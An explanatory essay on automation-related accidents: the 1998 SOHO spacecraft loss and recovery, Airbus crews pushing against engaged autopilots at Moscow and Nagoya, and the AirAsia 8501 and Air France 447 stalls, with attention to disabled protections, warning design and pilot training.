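The board criticised the operators for starting to recover SOHO "almost immediately" after each of the two safe-mode entries. According to the board's timeline, they began 2 hours and 9 minutes after the first and 46 minutes after the second. Those periods are short compared with 48 hours, but they would have been long enough to check one gyroscope. The team worked on the recovery without finding out the gyroscope's condition, which was what it most needed to know.

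It is unclear whether safe mode could have lasted 48 hours with Gyro A stopped. The board called it unstable in that condition, but later events suggest that it could cope with a slow roll. When engineers recovered SOHO in September, they reduced its rotation to 0.86 degrees per second and deliberately triggered safe mode without roll control. The spacecraft locked on to the Sun about four minutes later.

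After the first safe-mode entry in June, SOHO was hardly rolling. If the thrusters added roll at a steady rate, their 44-second firing before the second entry would have left it rolling at roughly 1 degree per second, close to the rate that safe mode handled in September. The board also found that SOHO was still facing the Sun after the second entry, with adequate power and safe temperatures. So waiting in safe mode would probably have been safe, even though the operators were wrong about the gyroscopes.

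The operators had reasons to hurry. The plan for 24–29 June included calibrations, manoeuvres and a software change, with no spare time and no extra staff. A NASA simulation had found problems in the plan, and people were still working on them while the team carried it out. When the spacecraft entered safe mode the second time, the Matra Marconi Space engineer was busy with those simulation results and with a scientist's request to service an instrument. The board found that nobody at either agency was clearly responsible for putting the spacecraft's safety ahead of its scientific output. NASA Safety Center's *The Million-Mile Rescue* points out that the mission lost three months of science because of the rush to resume it.

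In March 1998, a shortcut during recovery from safe mode caused SOHO to enter safe mode again, but the spacecraft came through without lasting damage. The board thought this gave the operators false confidence that they could recover it again. After those events, someone recommended a full review of the ground software and procedures, but the team put other work first.

SOHO had recovered from all four of its earlier safe-mode entries, but the operators had not used the faulty shutdown option before any of those recoveries. The team's trust in the recovery routine was not calibrated, because it came from cases in which Gyro A could still restart.

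### Protections that depend on someone turning them back on

According to the NASA/ESA report, SOHO's on-board software could protect the spacecraft from any single equipment failure or ground error when correctly configured. That night the operators' commands contained several errors. One sequence left the restart function disabled, another set Gyro B's gain wrongly, and then the operators switched Gyro B off.

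SOHO could not return to work without its operators, and the computer fired the thrusters using a gyroscope that was not spinning. The loss therefore does not simply show that people should have left the automation alone. Leveson treats it as a "system accident", in which the components work as specified but their combined behaviour is dangerous. That fits SOHO well, because the computer handled its input as designed, but the operators had removed the conditions that made the design safe.

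Freed, Bonasso and colleagues describe this danger in general terms, without discussing SOHO, in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*. When automation resumes after a person has worked on a system, it may rely on a step the person forgot, such as turning a valve. They recommend that software verify the conditions for an action before taking it. On SOHO, such a check could have stopped the computer from using Gyro A until the gyro was spinning.

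The same paper describes a safer way to suspend a protection. Engineers testing a water-recycling system at NASA's Johnson Space Center sometimes had to clear its tubes by hand, which lowered the pressure and triggered an automatic shutdown. The software team let them suspend the shutdown for 20 minutes, during which the system still gave the warning. The protection then came back on automatically.

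SOHO's restart function had no such timer. Once the operators disabled the function, it stayed off until somebody sent a command to turn it back on. A timer would not suit every protection, because a protection that turns back on in the middle of a job can do harm. But restarting Gyro A unnecessarily would have caused only some wear.

### The rescue

ESA and Matra Marconi Space formed an investigation team within hours of the loss, and by 28 June it was working with NASA at Goddard. According to Vandenbussche, the engineers calculated that SOHO would stay near its orbit until mid-November and then drift away around the Sun, so they had a deadline but also time to prepare. They also found that its panels would gradually turn towards the sunlight and after about 90 days would face it for half of each rotation.

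On 23 July, the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico beamed a radar signal at SOHO, and a NASA antenna in California picked up the echo. The echo showed that the spacecraft was where the engineers had predicted and was turning about once a minute. The engineers received its radio signal on 3 August and readable data five days later.

Power was so short that they had to ration it at almost every step. Sending data took 105 watts, but the batteries gained charge only when SOHO used less than 67. About a quarter of the 200 kilograms of fuel had frozen, and thawing the tank took 275 hours of heating, with pauses to recharge the batteries.

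The engineers compared four ways of turning SOHO back towards the Sun and spent three weeks preparing the one they chose. They abandoned an attempt on 9 September and succeeded a week later. In the successful attempt, they tested the thrusters first, then slowed the spin in stages, checking the results after each one. SOHO returned to normal operation on 25 September.

All 12 scientific instruments still worked, although temperatures had ranged from about 100°C to below −120°C. Two of the three gyroscopes no longer worked. That December, NASA's *SOHO Re-Certification Board Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998) called for more staff and stronger management, and warned that the lack of a spare gyroscope made future recoveries riskier. The operators had stopped Gyro A in June to make it last longer. The last working gyroscope failed within six months of that decision, 18 days after the review.

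Engineers then wrote software that let SOHO fly without gyroscopes, and it was manoeuvring again by 1 February 1999. In June 2026, ESA announced that its member states had endorsed another extension of the mission.

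## Moscow 1991 and Nagoya 1994: pilots pushing against an engaged autopilot

In the early 1990s, the pilots of two Airbus airliners pushed the control column forward to lower the nose while the autopilot was still engaged and commanding a climb. Over Moscow in February 1991, the aircraft stalled four times, but everyone survived. At Nagoya in April 1994, the same conflict between pilot and autopilot led to a crash that killed 264 people.

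### How a push can store up a climb

Two surfaces on the tail raise and lower an airliner's nose. The horizontal stabiliser, which is the whole tailplane, tilts slowly. The elevator, a smaller hinged surface along its rear edge, responds quickly to the control column. Holding the elevator away from neutral takes effort, so the pilot or the autopilot then trims the aircraft by tilting the stabiliser until the column needs no force.

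On the Airbus A300-600 and A310, a pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevator. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) on the Nagoya crash gives the main account of how this worked. In go-around mode, used to abandon a landing and climb away, a push of about 20 kilograms on the control column freed the elevator from the autopilot's motor, but the autopilot stayed engaged and kept control of the stabiliser. As the push held the aircraft below its planned climb, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser further nose-up to compensate.

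The stabiliser has about three times the elevator's area, so each degree it moves has much more effect. Suppose, for illustration, that one degree of stabiliser cancels two degrees of elevator. The pilot pushes the elevator four degrees nose-down, and over the next few seconds the autopilot cancels this with two degrees of stabiliser. The pilot pushes four degrees further, and the autopilot adds another two. The elevator can move only 15 degrees nose-down, so it reaches its limit by the time the stabiliser has moved 7.5 degrees.

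Because the stabiliser moves slowly, each push works at first, which encourages the pilot to push again. But if the pilot then eases off, all the stabiliser tilt that has built up takes effect. Adding power raises the nose further, because the engines hang below the wings.

### Four stalls over Moscow

On 11 February 1991, an Interflug A310 from Berlin was approaching Moscow when air traffic control told the crew to go around. They selected go-around mode at 1,275 feet. The aircraft was light and climbed quickly, so the pilot pushed the column to reduce the climb. The autopilot trimmed against the push until the elevator was 14 degrees nose-down and the stabiliser 12 degrees nose-up.

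At about 1,500 feet, the autopilot automatically changed to the mode for levelling off at a chosen altitude. The crew were still pushing, and in that mode a firm push did disconnect the autopilot. But the stabiliser stayed where it was, and the engines stayed at high power. The nose rose to 88 degrees, almost vertical, and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled at about 4,300 feet, dived below 1,500 feet and climbed steeply again. It went through this cycle four times, reaching 11,755 feet on the last climb.

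According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, which drew on the German investigation, the crew believed all this time that the autopilot was still engaged and had not noticed the stabiliser's position. They regained control at about 8,700 feet, after reducing thrust in the fourth dive and unintentionally touching the electric trim switch. This trimmed the nose down, which was the right remedy. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Airbus A310-304 D-AOAC, Monday 11 February 1991* lists no deaths among the 109 people aboard and only minor damage.

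### One hundred seconds at Nagoya

China Airlines Flight 140, an A300-600R from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya in good weather on the night of 26 April 1994. The first officer was flying by hand, with the autopilots off, and at about 1,070 feet accidentally pressed the go lever, which selects go-around mode and adds thrust. The lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction as a pilot's hand when reducing thrust.

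The captain noticed at once and told the first officer to disengage go-around mode. The aircraft levelled off above its proper descent path. Thirteen seconds after the lever press, one pilot engaged both autopilots without announcing it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not establish which one, but thought the crew might have wanted the autopilots' help in regaining the descent path. Go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilots began to fly a go-around.

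| Seconds after the lever press | Event | Elevator, nose-down | Stabiliser, nose-up | Nose above the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer presses the go lever | 0.3° | 5.3° | 4.0° |
| 13 | Both autopilots engage in go-around mode | 3.5° | 5.3° | 5.3° |
| 26 | The aircraft is descending again | 6.0° | 9.5° | 1.8° |
| 32 | The stabiliser nears its limit | 8.5° | 12.3° | 3.5° |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots | 9.9° | 12.3° | 5.5° |
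| 52 | Stall protection adds thrust | 9.9° | 12.3° | 8.6° |
| 58 | The captain takes over | 14.1° | 12.3° | 10.6° |
| 66 | The captain adds thrust to go around | 14.1° | 12.3° | 21.5° |
| 80 | The stall warning sounds | 11.7° | 8.1° | 52.2° |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground | | | |

Between 13 and 32 seconds, the first officer added five degrees of elevator while the autopilots added seven degrees of stabiliser. The nose still dropped at first and the aircraft began to descend, partly because the first officer had also reduced thrust, so for a few seconds the push must have seemed to be working. Then the nose began to rise, although the first officer was pushing harder than before.

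The captain kept telling the first officer to push, and twice pointed out that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The first officer disconnected the autopilots at 44 seconds but reported, "I still cannot push it down." The stabiliser had stayed at 12.3 degrees. A few seconds later, the first officer eased the push slightly and the nose rose further.

That set off the "alpha floor" protection, which applies full thrust when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. This is meant to prevent a stall, but because the stabiliser was so far nose-up, the extra thrust pitched the aircraft up towards one. The commission thought the aircraft would soon have reached the triggering angle anyway.

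The captain took over, reduced thrust and pushed the column fully forward, apparently still hoping to land. Eight seconds later the captain gave up on landing and applied full thrust to climb away, and the first officer retracted the flaps. Both actions raised the nose further. The speed fell below 75 knots. The aircraft stalled, reached its highest point at about 1,730 feet and crashed beside the runway. Seven of the 271 people aboard survived, all with serious injuries.

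When the autopilots engaged, the crew could safely have either let them climb the aircraft and then made another approach, or disconnected them and kept flying by hand. The danger came from doing part of each, as it did at Überlingen.

### What the crew could have known

The display at the top of each pilot's main screen showed go-around mode, and the captain read it correctly. But pressing the button for landing mode did not cancel a go-around, because the pilots first had to select other modes for both climb and direction. The commission concluded that they had probably tried only the landing button.

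The two pilots also had different information. The captain could see the mode but could not feel how hard the column was resisting, and the first officer, who could feel it, did not mention it until after disconnecting the autopilots.

Nothing drew the pilots' attention to the stabiliser. Its position appeared on two indicators between the seats, beside trim wheels that turned as it moved, but these were easy to miss in a dark cockpit while the pilots watched the runway. Airbus had originally designed a warning to sound whenever the stabiliser moved. British regulators asked the company to reduce its excessive use during automatic landings, and Airbus silenced it entirely whenever an autopilot was in command. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission believed that a continuous sound would have alerted the crew.

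From January 1991, the aircraft's manual warned that an autopilot in landing or go-around mode would trim against a pilot's push, with possibly hazardous results. However, the same page presented overpowering the autopilot as a protection in case it behaved abnormally. A pilot who suspected a fault could take this as permission to push. Another passage told pilots more clearly to disconnect an autopilot whose behaviour seemed abnormal. In June 1991, Airbus issued a bulletin that described almost exactly what later happened at Nagoya.

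The pilots' training had not reliably taught them this. In 1992 an instructor had marked the first officer as having completed an exercise on misuse of the autopilot in a go-around, but investigators could not find out what the exercise had involved. The captain's training checklist did not include it, and the simulator he trained in, in Thailand, reportedly did not reproduce what happens when a pilot overpowers the autopilot in go-around mode.

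A pilot had good reason to expect a different result from pushing on the column, because in most modes of this aircraft a push of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot. While the autopilot was capturing the descent path, a pilot could press on the column to help it, and it resumed control when the pilot let go. A firm push left the autopilot engaged and trimming the other way only in go-around mode and the last part of an automatic landing.

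The captain had also flown Boeing 747s. The commission thought this experience might have led the captain to believe that a pilot could overpower the autopilot by hand. It also thought the crew might have mistaken the A300's helping function for a general ability to overpower the autopilot.

The captain may also have been unaware that the autopilots were on. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, argued this in comments printed with the Japanese report. Two seconds after the autopilots engaged, the captain told the first officer to watch outside, and soon afterwards to push down, which are instructions for someone flying by hand. The BEA thought it most likely that the first officer had engaged the autopilots without telling the captain. The argument is persuasive, though it rests on a few ambiguous words.

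### A modification that waited for a repair

Nagoya was the fourth serious case of this kind. In 1985, the crew of an A300-600 pushed against an autopilot that was holding altitude, and the nose rose to 24 degrees before they recovered. In 1988, Airbus responded by making the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applied 15 kilograms of force to the control column, except in go-around mode and during the last part of an automatic landing.

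In January 1989, two years before the Moscow incident, the captain of an A300 approaching Helsinki accidentally pressed the go lever and pushed the column to spare the passengers an abrupt climb. The nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots. The crew recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand.

On 24 June 1993, Airbus issued a bulletin that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. The commission concluded that this modification would have prevented the out-of-trim condition at Nagoya. The aircraft was well above 400 feet at the time, and overpowering the autopilot nose-down took about 20 kilograms of force, so a push strong enough to start the conflict would already have passed the 15-kilogram limit and disconnected the autopilot.

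But Airbus classed the modification as "recommended" rather than mandatory, and the bulletin listed operational and passenger-comfort benefits. China Airlines received the bulletin in July 1993 and decided to modify each flight control computer the next time it needed repair. The airline had sent eight of the computers for repair in 1992, but it sent none in the ten months between the bulletin and the crash.

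The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a page on the accident's lessons, attributes the airline's failure to see how important the change was partly to the bulletin's classification. That seems fair, since an engineer who reads about passenger comfort has little reason to take a working computer out of an aircraft. After the crash, the French authorities made the modification compulsory in August 1994, and China Airlines finished the work by early September.

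Letting a push disconnect the autopilot also creates a risk that a pilot who merely grips the column firmly may disconnect it by accident. The 1993 bulletin listed avoiding such disconnections among its improvements. An unnoticed disconnection could be dangerous close to the ground, which may be why Airbus kept the exception below 400 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board instead recommended that sufficient force on the controls disconnect the autopilot at any height and in any mode.

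### Design or crew?

The Japanese investigation's report lists 12 causal factors, only five of which concern the crew's actions or awareness alone. The others include the position of the go lever, the missing warning, the unclear manual and the delay in making the modification compulsory. This list is more balanced than the FAA's description of the investigation as focused mainly on crew error.

The BEA thought that the Japanese report gave too little weight to basic flying. Pilots learn in their first hours of training to trim away a steady force on the column, and in any aircraft a column that is very hard to hold is a sign of bad trim. They also learn to disconnect an autopilot that does something unexpected. The manual's procedure for abnormal pitch was to hold the trim wheel, disconnect the autopilot and trim by hand. None of this required the crew to work out what had gone wrong, and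 the Helsinki crew had saved their aircraft by using the trim wheel.

The BEA also defended the decision not to make the modification compulsory earlier. Official investigators had blamed operational causes for both the Helsinki and Moscow incidents and had not recommended changing the autopilot after either one. The Moscow pilots had flown only the Ilyushin 18, which carried a crew of at least four, and the German investigators thought that managing a modern cockpit with two had put them under too much pressure. The BEA argued against a new alarm on the grounds that too many alarms make flying less safe.

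The BEA was right that ordinary technique could have saved the aircraft, but its argument that a design change could wait is less convincing. Each incident had special circumstances, but four crews in nine years made the same mistake, two of them after accidentally pressing the same lever. That pattern is hard to explain by individual weakness. The FAA notes that the design relied on pilots not continuing to push against an engaged autopilot, and the 1985 incident had already shown that they might. In June 1994, the BEA itself recommended studying modifications that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot overpowered it in these modes, and said that the resulting changes should be mandatory.

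### Opposing the autopilot and disconnecting it

In go-around mode on the unmodified A300-600, the pilot had several ways to intervene, and they affected the stabiliser very differently.

| Pilot's action | Autopilot | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the column | Stays engaged | Tilts further nose-up |
| Presses the electric trim switch | Stays engaged | Does not respond to the switch |
| Presses the disconnect button | Disengages | Stays where the autopilot left it |
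| Turns the trim wheel by hand | Disengages | Moves as the pilot turns the wheel |

A pilot who disconnects the autopilot before pushing avoids the conflict. Disconnecting it afterwards stops it from adding more nose-up trim but does not remove the trim it has already applied. At Moscow the autopilot disconnected before the first stall, and at Nagoya it was off for the last 56 seconds.

The first officer at Nagoya tried the electric trim switch at three points while the autopilots were engaged and the switch could not work. It would have worked during the 14 seconds between the disconnection and the captain's takeover, but the cockpit recorder picked up no further use of it in that time. The first officer may have decided that the switch was useless, or may have been too busy pushing.

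An incident near Paris five months later suggests roughly how long trimming would have taken. On 24 September 1994, the captain of an A310 approaching Orly was flying by hand when the automatic throttle unexpectedly added power. The captain held the trim switch nose-up while pushing the column forward, and the stabiliser moved 8.3 degrees in about ten seconds. At that rate, the first officer at Nagoya could have removed the seven degrees of trim applied by the autopilots in eight or nine seconds. The alpha floor protection added thrust eight seconds after the disconnection, so a pilot who began trimming at once would have had just about enough time.

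The Orly aircraft then behaved much as the other two had. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Airbus A310-325 YR-LCA, Saturday 24 September 1994*, its nose rose to 60 degrees and it stalled, and the crew regained control only about 800 feet above the ground. No autopilot was engaged, so a stabiliser far out of trim is dangerous whether a computer or a pilot moved it there. The warning sound that the Nagoya crew lacked was audible throughout those ten seconds at Orly, but it did not stop the captain. A pilot operating the trim expects to hear it, though, so the sound might still have helped a crew who did not know the stabiliser was moving.

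The FAA concludes that a pilot who has to override an automatic flight system for more than a moment should also disconnect it. In its later guidance on stalls, it tells pilots to disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle first, then push the nose down, using nose-down trim as needed. They should add thrust only after that, and carefully, because full power is not always necessary.

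## AirAsia 8501 and Air France 447: small faults followed by loss of control

Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and AirAsia Flight 8501 in 2014 were both Airbus aircraft that developed a fault in cruise but could still fly. In both cases the autopilot disconnected, the computers stopped preventing a stall at almost the same moment, and a copilot flying by hand pulled the nose up. Each aircraft climbed, stalled and hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The two accidents killed 390 people. At Nagoya, by contrast, the autopilot had been working against the pilots.

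### What the computers normally prevent

The pilot of a modern Airbus flies with a sidestick, a short lever beside the seat that sends electrical signals to the flight-control computers. The computers turn those signals into movements of the control surfaces according to rules that Airbus calls "control laws". In normal law, which applies when everything works, the computers also keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads in which it can fly safely.

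The most important limit here is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical point, beyond which lift falls and the wing is stalled. An aircraft can stall at any speed and with its nose in any position. To recover, the pilot has to reduce the angle, normally by lowering the nose. In normal law, the aircraft won't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

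After certain failures, the computers switch to alternate law, which has fewer protections. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), the Indonesian safety investigators' account of the AirAsia accident, gives the limits for that A320 with its flaps and slats retracted.

| | Normal law | Alternate law |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Held below the stall | No firm limit; a gentle nose-down signal and a stall warning |
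| Nose above or below the horizon | At most 30° up or 15° down | No limit |
| Bank | At most 67°, returning to 33° if the pilot lets go | No limit |
| Load | Between −1 g and 2.5 g | Much the same |

A chime and a message on the central screen alert the pilots to the failure. On the pilot's main display, amber crosses replace the green marks that show the nose-up and nose-down limits, and a red and black strip marks the speeds at which the stall warning will sound. The change is harder to notice through the stick, which still controls the nose in much the same way. The computers also still trim the stabiliser automatically, so the aircraft responds familiarly when a pilot pulls back, but without the usual limit.

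### A cracked joint and a circuit breaker

The A320's rudder travel limiter reduces how far the rudder can move at high speed, to protect the structure from excessive loads. On the AirAsia aircraft, cracked solder joints in the limiter's electronics made it fail intermittently. Maintenance records listed 23 such faults during 2014, occurring increasingly often. Technicians usually reset a computer and ran a test. The manual called for replacing the electronics if the problem persisted, but the aircraft kept passing the test, so they treated each fault as solved.

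The fault was annoying but not dangerous. If both channels of the limiter fail, the limiter stays at its last setting, and the rudder, autopilot and automatic thrust keep working. On 19 December, the fault appeared 22 times in two flights. Each time, the crew followed the instructions on the screen and switched two buttons off and on again, and the limiter recovered.

On 25 December, the captain who later commanded Flight 8501 encountered the same fault in the same aircraft before departure. He saw an engineer clear it by resetting the circuit breakers of the two flight augmentation computers, which control the limiter and several other functions. He asked whether he could do that himself, and the engineer said he could whenever the instruction appeared on the screen.

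Three days later he was flying from Surabaya to Singapore with a copilot at the controls. The fault appeared three times in 13 minutes, and the crew used the buttons each time, but they responded differently to the fourth fault.

| Seconds from autopilot disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| −68 | The limiter fails for the fourth time |
| −16 | The first augmentation computer loses power |
| 0 | The second loses power; the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect, alternate law begins and the rudder moves 2° left |
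| 9 | The copilot makes the first stick input, with the aircraft banked 54° to the left |
| 12 | The stall warning sounds for about a second |
| 33 | The stall warning returns, and is soon continuous |
| 57 | The aircraft reaches 38,500 feet, banked 104° |
| 231 | The recording ends just above the sea |

The flight recorder does not register circuit breakers directly. KNKT inferred that someone had reset them because the data matched the pattern from 25 December, when people had reset them on the ground. A breaker can also trip by itself, but it then stays out until a person pushes it in, and power returned to both computers. AIN (2015) reported that the recorder showed the reset, whereas the investigators called it "likely". Their reasoning is strong, and no other explanation fits the return of power as well.

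The second computer's breakers are behind the copilot's seat, so a pilot has to leave their seat to reach them. That may be why the captain made no stick input for the first 19 seconds, though the recordings cannot confirm it. Restoring the power did not restore the computers' functions, because nobody switched the buttons off and on again, which was also necessary.

The handbook told crews to reset in flight only the computers on a list, which did not include these two. But it also said that crews must "fully understand the consequences" before acting on any other computer, which a reader could take as permission. The captain had seen the reset work and may have thought he understood it, but he had seen it on the ground, where the autopilot was not engaged and so could not disconnect. SOHO's operators made a similar mistake when they switched off a gyroscope without allowing for what else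 depended on it.

### Two sticks that cancelled each other

With the rudder off centre, the aircraft rolled at 6 degrees per second for nine seconds without correction, reaching the 54-degree bank. The copilot then moved the stick sharply right and well back, and the bank fell to 9 degrees within about two seconds. He then moved the stick fully left, and the aircraft banked again, to 53 degrees. KNKT suggests he may have done this because the fast roll felt like tipping over to the right. This is plausible, but it is an inference about what he felt.

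The copilot's continued pull on the stick was the greater danger. He eased it forward at the first stall warning and the warning stopped, as it should. Then he pulled again, and the aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet per minute. The captain repeatedly called out the contradictory instruction "pull down", and the copilot tended to pull back further after these calls.

The captain also pushed his own stick forward. Airbus sidesticks are not mechanically linked, and when both pilots move them, the computers add the two inputs. As the aircraft fell through about 28,000 feet, the captain was pushing 15 degrees forward and the copilot was pulling 16 degrees back. The sum was one degree of nose-up command, so the captain's correct action had no effect.

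He could have disabled the other stick by holding down a button on his own. If he had held it for 40 seconds, the other stick would have stayed disabled after he let go. He pressed the button twice, for two seconds and for five. A spoken alert normally announces that both sticks are moving, but the stall warning suppressed it. At Nagoya, the first officer could at least feel resistance when pushing.

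By then, the aircraft no longer looked stalled. Its wings and nose were roughly level and its engines were at cruise power, yet it was falling at about 12,000 feet per minute. The air was meeting the wing at 40 degrees, but the cockpit did not display this angle of attack, and the pilots had practised stalls with the nose high. Less than 40 seconds before the end, the captain asked for a different source of air data, which suggests that he suspected the instruments.

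### Air France 447 and the missing airspeed

The captain of Flight 447 went to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. Two copilots were in charge of the A330, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, at night and in cloud. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) traces the start of the emergency to the pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which the computers use to calculate speed. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes, a fault that usually clears by itself within a minute or two.

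The problem was known before the accident. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Air France had begun fitting new probes to its aircraft two days earlier. The European regulator had reviewed earlier icing events and decided not to require the new probes, much as the authorities had left the autopilot modification optional before the Nagoya crash.

The aircraft has three independent speed measurements. When they disagreed too much, the computers rejected them, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law. Handing control to the pilots was reasonable, since an autopilot that relies on a false speed can endanger the aircraft. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60 and stayed wrong for 29 seconds. The standby instrument took about a minute to recover.

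The copilot in the right-hand seat took control. He corrected a roll with very large stick movements and raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose to a little above 6 degrees, but the aircraft was still climbing and had already lost about 50 knots. At normal cruising speed, an A330 flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning, which corresponds to a margin of about 40 knots.

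The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The copilot selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The automatic trim followed his inputs and moved the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, and it stayed there until the end of the flight. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, it was falling at 10,000 feet per minute.

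The recorders show what the copilot did with the stick, but not why. BEA notes that he had been uneasy about the weather and had wanted to climb above the cloud. Pilots also learn to fear flying too fast. Around the time of the stall warning, an arrow on the speed display probably showed the aircraft accelerating, an error caused by the probe's recovery.

The flight director may also have misled him. It is a pair of bars on the main display that shows a pilot how to follow the path the automation has selected. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed, but nobody switched them off, so they came back whenever two readings matched. At one point they indicated a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, and later, while the stall warning was sounding, a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The recorders cannot show whether he was following them.

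### Why the warning stopped as the stall got worse

The A330's stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading passes a threshold. Small vanes measure this angle, but they need enough airflow to be reliable. The designers therefore made the system reject the readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, largely to prevent false alarms.

The stall warning's designers had not allowed for an aircraft falling at an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The measured speeds dropped below the limit for valid angle readings, so the system rejected the readings and the warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the stall was now much deeper. About half a minute later the copilot lowered the nose. The measured speeds rose, the angle readings became valid again and the warning came back.

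| Action during the deep stall | Measured speed | Angle-of-attack reading | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the nose up | Below 60 knots | Rejected | Silent |
| Lower the nose a little | Above 60 knots | Valid, and far too high | Sounds |
| Keep the nose down until the wing recovers | Rising | Valid, and normal | Silent |

A pilot who judged by the sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it cured it. To get from the condition in the second row of the table to the one in the third, the pilot would have had to keep pushing the nose down while the warning sounded.

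The reversal cannot explain how the aircraft came to stall, because the warning had been working correctly for almost a minute while the copilot pulled back on the stick. It is also uncertain how much the reversal affected him afterwards. The warning returned ten times, and BEA linked two of those returns to nose-up inputs, so the sound did not consistently follow the right action. AVweb points out that none of the pilots ever mentioned the warning or the stall. They may have heard the warning and dismissed it, or hardly taken it in. The investigators cite research in which people under heavy workload missed rare alarms, especially ones that seemed to conflict with what they could see.

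The stall warning may have been easier to dismiss because it had already sounded twice, very briefly, within ten seconds of the autopilot disconnecting. Its threshold depends on speed, and the blocked probes made the aircraft seem so slow that the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, which cut the warning short. In similar incidents on other flights, many crews thought the stall warning did not fit the rest of the situation.

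Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that the investigators called for a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds. One remedy would be to keep the warning on until a valid reading shows that the wing has recovered, but a failed sensor could then leave it sounding for the rest of the flight.

### Would the aircraft have been safe if the crews had done less?

The limiter fault on AirAsia 8501 did not threaten the flight, and the crews who met it 22 times in a day had come to no harm. Until the computers lost power, the captain could have gone on using the buttons or left the limiter failed. But he had no approved way to silence the recurring caution. A cancel button would have silenced it, but the manual reserved that for false alarms.

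Once the autopilot had disconnected, doing nothing became dangerous, because alternate law has no bank limit and the aircraft would not have levelled itself with the rudder off centre. The copilot needed to make a prompt, moderate correction to the right with almost no pull on the sidestick, but acted too late and then made inputs that were too large.

The evidence for Air France 447 is better, because the BEA simulated the flight without the copilot's inputs. The aircraft would have rolled gradually, but its nose angle and altitude would have changed little. The simulation covers only about the first 49 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, by which time the left-hand speed display was correct again. So the pilots needed to attend to the bank but hardly needed to change the pitch.

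Thirteen other A330 and A340 flights that lost reliable airspeed in cruise all stayed within the flight envelope. Apart from some deliberate descents, they kept within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, and every crew was able to use the autopilot again. None of the records shows a crew carrying out the official procedure, which begins by setting a fixed nose angle and thrust. Most crews held the aircraft steady or descended a little. The investigators could study only events with enough data, so the thirteen are not a random sample, but they show that ordinary pilots could manage the failure.

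Obeying the stall warning mattered as well as restraint. In 2003, both pilots of a TAM A330 pulled back after their probes iced up, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. The pilots did far more than necessary, but they survived because they pushed the nose down hard each time the warning sounded. Loads swung between almost 2 g and slightly below zero, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

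After the stall, both crews needed to push the stick firmly forward and keep pushing while the aircraft lost a lot of height. Doing less would not have saved either aircraft. Flight 447's stabiliser was 13 degrees nose-up, so releasing the stick would not have lowered the nose far enough. Its crew also needed to keep pushing when doing so brought back the stall warning.

### Training for stalls and for surprise

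The Air France copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed and for stalls, but in conditions unlike those they faced. Their simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed took place below 10,000 feet, and pilots who had done it told BEA that it involved little or no surprise. The copilots had practised stalls at low altitude when first qualifying on the A320, and the airline did not repeat the exercise in regular training. The stall procedure at the time was to lower the nose and apply full thrust together, losing as little height as possible. At high altitude the engines have little spare thrust, and adding it raises the nose, as it did at Nagoya.

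A group of manufacturers and the FAA replaced that procedure with the nose-first one the FAA now teaches. Airbus described the new procedure in its safety magazine in January 2011, almost four years before the AirAsia accident. Both AirAsia pilots had trained in stall recovery, and the copilot's first response to the warning was correct but did not last. The accident shows that pilots can know a procedure and still abandon it within seconds, though one accident cannot show that the new procedure failed.

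Neither AirAsia pilot had practised recovering an A320 from an extreme attitude. The airline's manual included this training, but the airline had not introduced it for the A320. The regulator did not require it, and according to the Airbus training manual, the flight-envelope protections made it unnecessary. This argument holds only in normal law. According to AVweb's *Air Asia Report*, the Indonesian investigation recommended mandatory training in these recoveries and clearer procedures for taking over control.

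Simulators were part of the difficulty because in 2012 they had no flight data for a fully developed stall. Pilots could use them to learn how to avoid one, but not what it felt like or how to recover. After another stall accident in 2009, the US National Transportation Safety Board had asked for simulators that could be used for both. An international working group also recommended that training include unexpected events and some practice in aerobatic aircraft. From March 2019, US rules required airline pilots to practise in a simulator how to recover from a full stall and how to fly by hand without reliable airspeed.

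It is harder to train pilots for surprise than for a stall. Research cited by KNKT found that a startle disrupts skilled movement for only five to ten seconds, which might explain a wild first input but not three minutes of pulling back on the stick. The longer-lasting problem is that pilots who have not been actively controlling the aircraft must work out what is happening while already flying it. Exercises that only startle pilots would do little to prepare them for this.

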